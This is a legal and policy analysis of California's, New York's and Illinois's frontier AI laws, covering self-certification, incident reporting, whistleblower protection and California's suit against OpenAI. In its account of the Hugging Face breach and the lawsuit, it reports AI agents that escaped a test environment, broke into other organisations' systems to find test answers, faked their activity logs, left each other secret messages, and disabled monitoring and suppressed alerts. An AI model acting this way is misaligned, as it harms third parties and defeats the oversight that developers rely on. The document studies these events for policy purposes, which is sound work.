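# Enforcing self-certification in frontier AI law: attorneys general, private suits, audits and the size of fines

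## What developers certify, and what the law can punish

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the wording is identical across the three, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats them as versions of a single template.

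All three laws rely on self-certification. The company assesses its own compliance, declares the result, and can act without an official's agreement. Under prior approval, which the United States requires for new medicines, a company may not sell a product until a public body has examined and approved it.

Under these laws, a developer self-certifies through several documents rather than a single signed certificate. It writes a safety framework, a report on each new model, and periodic summaries for a state agency. Together, these amount to a declaration that the developer has safety rules and follows them.

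Legislators considered stricter designs and dropped them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training a model, be able to shut the model down completely, and undergo an independent audit every year. Its successor, SB 53, left out all three provisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. The RAISE Act lost a similar clause after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS.

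The main argument for letting developers write their own rules is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument in defending mandated transparency as the right starting point. But CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI models, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". The strength of his objection depends on who else can check the developer's work and what a dishonest developer stands to lose.

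### The cycle under SB 53

A developer's duties depend on two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

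Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have crossed the computing threshold. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above it in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. California's legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when recommending new definitions. For now, the developer is the first to judge whether the Act applies to it.

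The duties concern catastrophic risk. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
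- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer then goes through these steps.

1. It writes a frontier AI framework, the document in which it sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk. The Act prescribes ten topics. Among them are the capability thresholds at which the developer will regard a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it will then apply, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally.
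2. It publishes the framework on its website and has to comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.
3. It assesses each new model in the way its framework lays down.
4. Before or at release, it publishes a transparency report. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to fulfil its framework. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report.
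5. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
6. It reports any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires actual harm.

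A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in a framework how it assesses its models, follow that description, and summarise the results of any assessments. It has no separate testing requirement, so a developer that commits to little testing has to do little. No official approves the framework or marks the assessments. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the Act gives it no power to reject a framework or hold back a release.

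### The four punishable acts

A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state for breaking a law, whether or not the breach hurt anyone. SB 53's penalty provision fits in two sentences, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces. Only the state's Attorney General may sue for the money, up to $1 million per violation, and only when a large frontier developer does one of four things:

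- fails to publish or transmit a compliant version of a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the Act requires;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Because the law requires documents to be "compliant", a developer can violate it with a document that exists but falls short. A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would presumably be a violation. A framework with a vague paragraph on each topic would be harder to challenge, since the developer need only describe how it "approaches" them.

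The ban on false statements has an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its model was safe therefore qualifies for the exception only if it had a reasonable basis for the belief.

The duty to follow one's own framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer decides how much to promise. Suppose one company commits never to release a model above a certain capability threshold until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards, while a competitor commits only to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both then release equally capable models above that threshold without an outside test, the first company has broken the law and the competitor probably has not. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to keep its commitments vague.

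Under the Act, a developer can also weaken the commitments in its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. It has 30 days to do so, which appears to let the change take effect before the public learns of it.

SB 53 does not punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model if the developer followed its framework, published its documents and told the truth. It also does not punish causing a catastrophe, although it does punish failing to report one. The Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Skipping the yearly review of the framework is not listed as a separate offence, though it might count as one if the framework promises the review.

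The Act's penalty provision covers only large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line must still publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but the provision does not penalize them if they fail to do so. It also does not cover retaliation against safety staff who report violations. The Act bans that retaliation in the Labor Code, where the employees themselves can sue.

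These omissions fit the legislature's intent. In the Act's opening findings, legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but they did not make due care a duty. That may change. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Baseline standards would let California judge a developer's conduct against standards the developer had not written.

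### Where New York and Illinois differ

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a rule that Future of Privacy Forum contrasted with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with a near-copy of the California text and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. None of the three laws now contains such a ban.

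New York's list of punishable acts is the same as California's, but some of the duties differ. In New York, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each framework topic, which may leave less room for vague descriptions. It must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months. New York also gives the responsible office, within the Department of Financial Services, a general power to make rules under the Act and to consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power that broad. However, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) point out in *The new frontier* that New York lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

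Illinois kept the whistleblower protections and adopted the 72-hour deadline, with reports going to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Its main addition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is a requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Failing to do so is a fifth punishable act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York.

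The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to have a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. Developers will already have frameworks written for California, and it is unclear from the text whether Illinois could penalise a breach of one during 2027.

New York and Illinois also require a filing that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which it renews every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. This works more like a registration than a licence. The developer gives its names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and pays a share of the cost of administering the law. Nothing in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* or its Illinois counterpart allows officials to refuse a filing because they think a model is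 unsafe. The agency itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, after notice and a hearing, and this is the only penalty in these laws that does not require the attorney general to go to court.

A future federal regime could replace some of these state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in each law that let a developer satisfy state duties by meeting substantially equivalent federal standards. In California and New York, these clauses cover only incident reporting. In Illinois, they can cover the whole Act if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

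Published summaries of the three laws disagree on some basic points, so the table follows the statutes. CSIS, for example, lists a 15-day deadline for incident reports in Illinois, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) in August still described the New York amendments as awaiting a vote.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who administers it | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
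| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| Private suits over violations | None for the civil penalty, and no express clause on other claims; safety staff may sue over retaliation | The Act creates no private right of action | The Act creates no private right of action |
| Independent audit required | No | No | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 |
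| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

### Three backstops

A backstop is any means by which someone other than the developer can check a self-certification or punish a false or broken one. The most familiar is a public enforcer, which in all three states is the attorney general. Another is a private right of action, a statutory right for people other than the government to sue over a violation. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create one, while California's Act does not address private suits beyond those by employees. The third backstop is an audit, by either a regulator or a third party. In a regulator audit, a public body with power to compel access examines a developer's records, models or practices; none of the three laws establishes such a procedure. In a third-party audit, an independent private body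 does the examining, either because the law requires it, as in Illinois, or because the developer allows it.

Whether a penalty deters a developer depends on its size and the chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is the product of the two. A 10% chance of paying $1 million gives an expected penalty of $100,000, the same as a 50% chance of paying $200,000. Legislatures set the maximum fine, but the chance of paying it depends first on whether anyone outside the company learns of the violation.

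## How violations come to light

An attorney general cannot sue over a violation that nobody outside the company knows about. The developer holds most of the evidence, including test results, activity logs, internal messages and what its staff remember. Under SB 53, outsiders can learn of a violation in four ways. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of internal risk assessments. Employees can report wrongdoing, and anyone can read the documents the developer publishes.

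Apart from employees' reports, the developer writes nearly all of this information itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, points out that a company documenting an incident is documenting harm, which a plaintiff must establish to sue for damages.

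### What an incident report contains

A report of a critical safety incident can be very short. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

The European Union's code of practice requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the corrective actions and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

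California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot demand copies, but the Office may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, though anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies involved. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

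Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of the bill in which the Attorney General ran the reporting system. Under the final Act, one agency receives the reports and another decides whether to sue, and the first has no duty to forward anything to the second. This matters because an incident report might also contain evidence of a violation, for example that a developer did not follow the safeguards in its own framework.

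### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether any state law would have forced OpenAI to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories, so the answer is the same for all three. Three of the categories need actual harm:

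1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. The breach injured nobody.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The known losses were nowhere near the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but again without injuring anyone.

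An incident can fall into the fourth category without causing injury or damage, but it must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The incident must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first condition, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may only have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public record did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Deception became much easier to argue after an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, found that the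 agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

Under the second condition, which concerns the setting, the statute excludes an evaluation only if the developer designed it to draw out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on a set task, so Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

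They expected the third condition to be the hardest. They argue that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the damage it could do, and that a breach with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury. One counterargument is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. A court would still have to decide whether the breach demonstrated a greater risk of harm on the scale the Act requires.

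Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the test is circular, because judging whether an incident involved deception, or indicated a greater risk to the public, requires the kind of detail that a report is supposed to provide. In practice the developer makes the first judgement, and a developer that doubts whether any one of the three conditions is met has a reason not to file.

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

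The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the statute accurately, and a state agency would gain little from a notice of every stolen password. But in this incident an AI company's own models carried out the attack. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, and a duty that mostly begins after someone has died or been injured serves that purpose badly.

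According to Mission Local, more incidents followed that SB 53 did not cover. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, about four months earlier, in which agents had hijacked a German website. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, after disclosures that SB 53, by the state's reading, had not required.

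### Confidential summaries of internal use

The Hugging Face breach began with models that OpenAI was using internally, including one it had not released. SB 53's periodic summaries cover this kind of use, so they could in principle alert the state before anyone is harmed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A thorough summary for that quarter might have included it.

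SB 53 sets no minimum standard for risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of gap gives companies an incentive to assess less, because they then have less to report.

The state also has little freedom to use what it receives. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may forward incident reports to the Legislature and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention these summaries, and the Office's annual report need only cover incidents. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, where the federal government usually leads.

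### Who can blow the whistle

An employee may know that the company skipped a test it had promised, or that a reassuring public statement was false. Before SB 53, reporting such things to the government would often have been risky, because California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations of law, and a broken safety promise was not necessarily illegal. SB 53 turned many of these promises into legal duties. According to the legal think tank LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reports a breach of these duties to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority to investigate, is now protected from retaliation. The protection applies even if the employee is mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred.

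SB 53 gives further protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a suitable person within the company.

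It is unclear how many people count as covered. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised the category as too narrow.

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits the protection for employees who report one. Suppose an OpenAI engineer with no safety responsibilities had wanted to warn the state about the Hugging Face breach before the news came out. If the breach was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI did not violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. To be protected, the engineer would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated SB 53 or some other law. A colleague on the safety team could instead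 have relied on the danger the breach posed, but only by pointing to a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

The protections do not cover contractors. The earlier bill extended them beyond employees, according to the same legislative analysis that described the Attorney General as receiving incident reports. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This gap is significant because frontier AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation either. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would risk their livelihood on that argument.

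Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. LawAI considers the reports to directors especially valuable. It also warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report, and that the Act does not explicitly forbid trying. The Act also does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

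### Remedies and rewards

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and SB 53 makes the case easier to win. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can issue an order against the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

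Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether whistleblowers can recover damages. SB 53's new whistleblower section does not mention damages, and Luskin called the remedies unclear. But the section preserves remedies under other state laws, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) reads the Act as letting covered employees seek damages for any harm they suffer. LawAI also expects damages to be available.

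The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation against an employee. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter such companies, though a lawsuit by the employee might. Luskin adds that litigation is costly for the employee.

Employees who win a retaliation lawsuit mostly recover what they lost. Reward programmes go further and pay people for the risk of coming forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor-protection law, runs the best-known American programme. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an informant whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.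 Contractors and other outsiders can qualify, and an informant with a lawyer can submit a tip anonymously.

The case for whistleblower rewards is strong in frontier AI because few people know how a company tests its models, and those who speak up may lose valuable shares and a career. Since a reward is paid only if the case succeeds, it would also encourage them to collect good evidence. The main worry is that employees would take weak tips to the government before giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

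Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little, however. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which does not exceed the SEC's threshold, so an informant would receive nothing. Without the threshold, the maximum penalty would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, and a smaller penalty would produce less. That may be too little for someone who might never work in the industry again. Larger rewards would require larger penalties or a separate source of money.

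### What outsiders can read

Anyone can spot some violations by comparing a developer's published framework with the reports on its models. Readers can see that a document is missing, that a framework omits a required topic, or that a new version drops an old commitment. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, but comparisons like this at least make the weakening visible.

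Published documents are much less useful for checking conduct. Suppose a framework promises an outside test before every release. If the report on a new model mentions no such test, a reader can alert the Attorney General to the possible breach, but if it describes a test that never took place, the reader will probably never find out. Redactions may hide further problems, and documents about released models may reveal little about the models a company uses only internally.

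### Proposals to widen incident reporting

Legislators considered a broader reporting duty before passing SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis records amendments that limited some reporting categories to incidents that result in harm. Many safety researchers would also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of incidents and notes that this is consistent with the wider safety science literature.

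Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most serious events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if no harm resulted. Because "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove, they would also require reports of any event likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking capabilities, and failures of safety or security measures. An agency would refine the list through rules and could investigate when a report left important questions unanswered.

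Broader reporting would take up companies' time and could expose their secrets. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit both problems. In an emergency, a developer could send a simple notice first and the details later, while less urgent events could go in periodic reports. The law could also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that they would not be worse off for finding problems in their own systems. These ideas seem workable, although a state agency would still need enough expert staff to use the information.

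On 21 August 2026, about a month after disclosing its role in the breach, OpenAI also called on California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. It had lobbied against the law the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

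The definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely but may be too narrow. It requires a risk to a third party, so a model that deceived its developer or disabled the developer's monitoring might not qualify. KQED reports that the day before OpenAI acknowledged the breach, it disclosed another incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the software platform GitHub. An escape like that might not qualify either, unless it threatened someone else's confidential information. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would cover both kinds of incident.

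Some observers suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the new monitoring duties only to large frontier developers.

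So far the legislature has not widened the reporting duty. Its session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two new laws on AI auditing from the session. In September, Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). At an Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

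Support for more reporting has grown since then. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's general approach as a critical first step but say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's recommendations of 18 November include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

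On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any of them passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Until a bill changes the definition, a developer whose models break into another company without injuring anyone can still argue that it has nothing to report.

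## Enforcement by attorneys general

California's emergency agency decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still investigated the breach and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, elected in California and most other states, who enforces many laws besides the frontier AI statutes. Bonta sued under two of those other laws.

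### From a tip to a judgment

A case usually starts with a news report, a complaint from the public or an employee's tip. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a new coding model. An attorney general may pursue or ignore such allegations.

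The office may begin by talking to the company. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) describes a conversation between Bonta and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. The conversation left Bonta "encouraged". Talks like this are quick and cheap, but the public may never learn what the company promised.

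The office can also serve an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers that comes before any lawsuit. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A company can object that a subpoena is too broad. If the company refuses to comply, the office has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

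The two sides' lawyers then argue over what the company must hand over and whether it broke the law. If they cannot settle, the attorney general files a complaint, which opens a lawsuit and lists the allegations and the remedies sought. Filing gives the state access to discovery, in which each side must turn over relevant evidence and its witnesses must answer questions under oath.

Many such cases end in a settlement, which can come at any stage. The company typically accepts conditions without admitting wrongdoing. If a judge enters those conditions as a court order, breaking them is contempt of court, and the state no longer has to prove that the underlying conduct was illegal.

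### Powers from SB 53 and from general law

SB 53 adds only a suit for civil penalties to this process. It gives the Attorney General no new power to inspect a developer, demand its documents or stop a release. The power to issue subpoenas and both claims in Bonta's suit come from general state law.

One claim uses the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The UCL is very broad because a business practice that violates almost any other law counts as "unlawful" under it. The Criterion AI notes that California has used the statute for decades against technology companies over privacy and deceptive advertising.

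The other claim is public nuisance, an interference with a right that a whole community shares. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a town's river. Bonta is applying this idea to the security of internet-connected computers.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | One of four listed acts by a large frontier developer | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with a right that a community or many people share |
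| Which public lawyers may sue | Attorney General only | Attorney General, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers | Attorney General and some local government lawyers |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty provision | Court orders and repayment of money | An order to end the nuisance |

SB 53 has by far the largest penalty, but a judge hearing a UCL or nuisance claim can also order the company to change its practices. For example, an order to keep test environments off the internet would reduce the danger directly, whereas a company could pay a penalty and carry on as before.

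### Why only the attorney general can sue

Giving one official the sole right to sue makes a new law more predictable. SB 53 contains many terms that no court has interpreted, such as a "materially false" statement or a "compliant" framework. If any competitor or campaign group could sue, developers might face several interpretations of them at once. A single office can choose its test cases and take consistent positions in them.

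An attorney general's office can also let minor violations go. A developer that files a report two days late during an emergency has broken the law, but a sensible official would treat that developer differently from one that hid an incident. Some states write this judgement into their general law. In its complaint against OpenAI, for example, the Florida Attorney General's Office had to state that it had investigated and found that suing would serve the public interest.

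Legislators also worry about weak suits. Private lawyers who earn a share of a settlement may sue hoping the defendant will pay to avoid the expense of a trial, while a public lawyer on a salary has less reason to do so. But a state's legal team can include private lawyers too, as Florida's does in its case against OpenAI, with lawyers from the firm Keller Postman.

The drawback of this arrangement is that if California's Attorney General decides not to bring a case, nobody else can seek SB 53's penalties, however strong the evidence. The Attorney General can use the same discretion to overlook a late report or a serious breach by a major local employer.

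### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's products. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets the state add others later.

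The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state treats that as further evidence of poor monitoring.

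Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but the state says those assurances were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of those policies as the continuous monitoring promised in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published account of how it manages severe risks.

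According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, since OpenAI's count could include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as one that attacked another company. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the undisclosed ones.

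The incidents the state does describe sound serious. It alleges attacks on databases of code that many applications depend on, on public information websites, and on foreign government databases containing health information. It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

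The state is asking the court for:

- orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the public nuisance;
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant, a total that depends on how the court counts violations;
- restitution of any money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained;
- disgorgement, a court order to give up profits made through unlawful conduct.

Disgorgement could far exceed the penalties, but it may be hard to calculate because OpenAI was testing these models, not selling them. The state would have to show that unsafe testing, or misleading statements about safety, produced an identifiable part of the company's profits.

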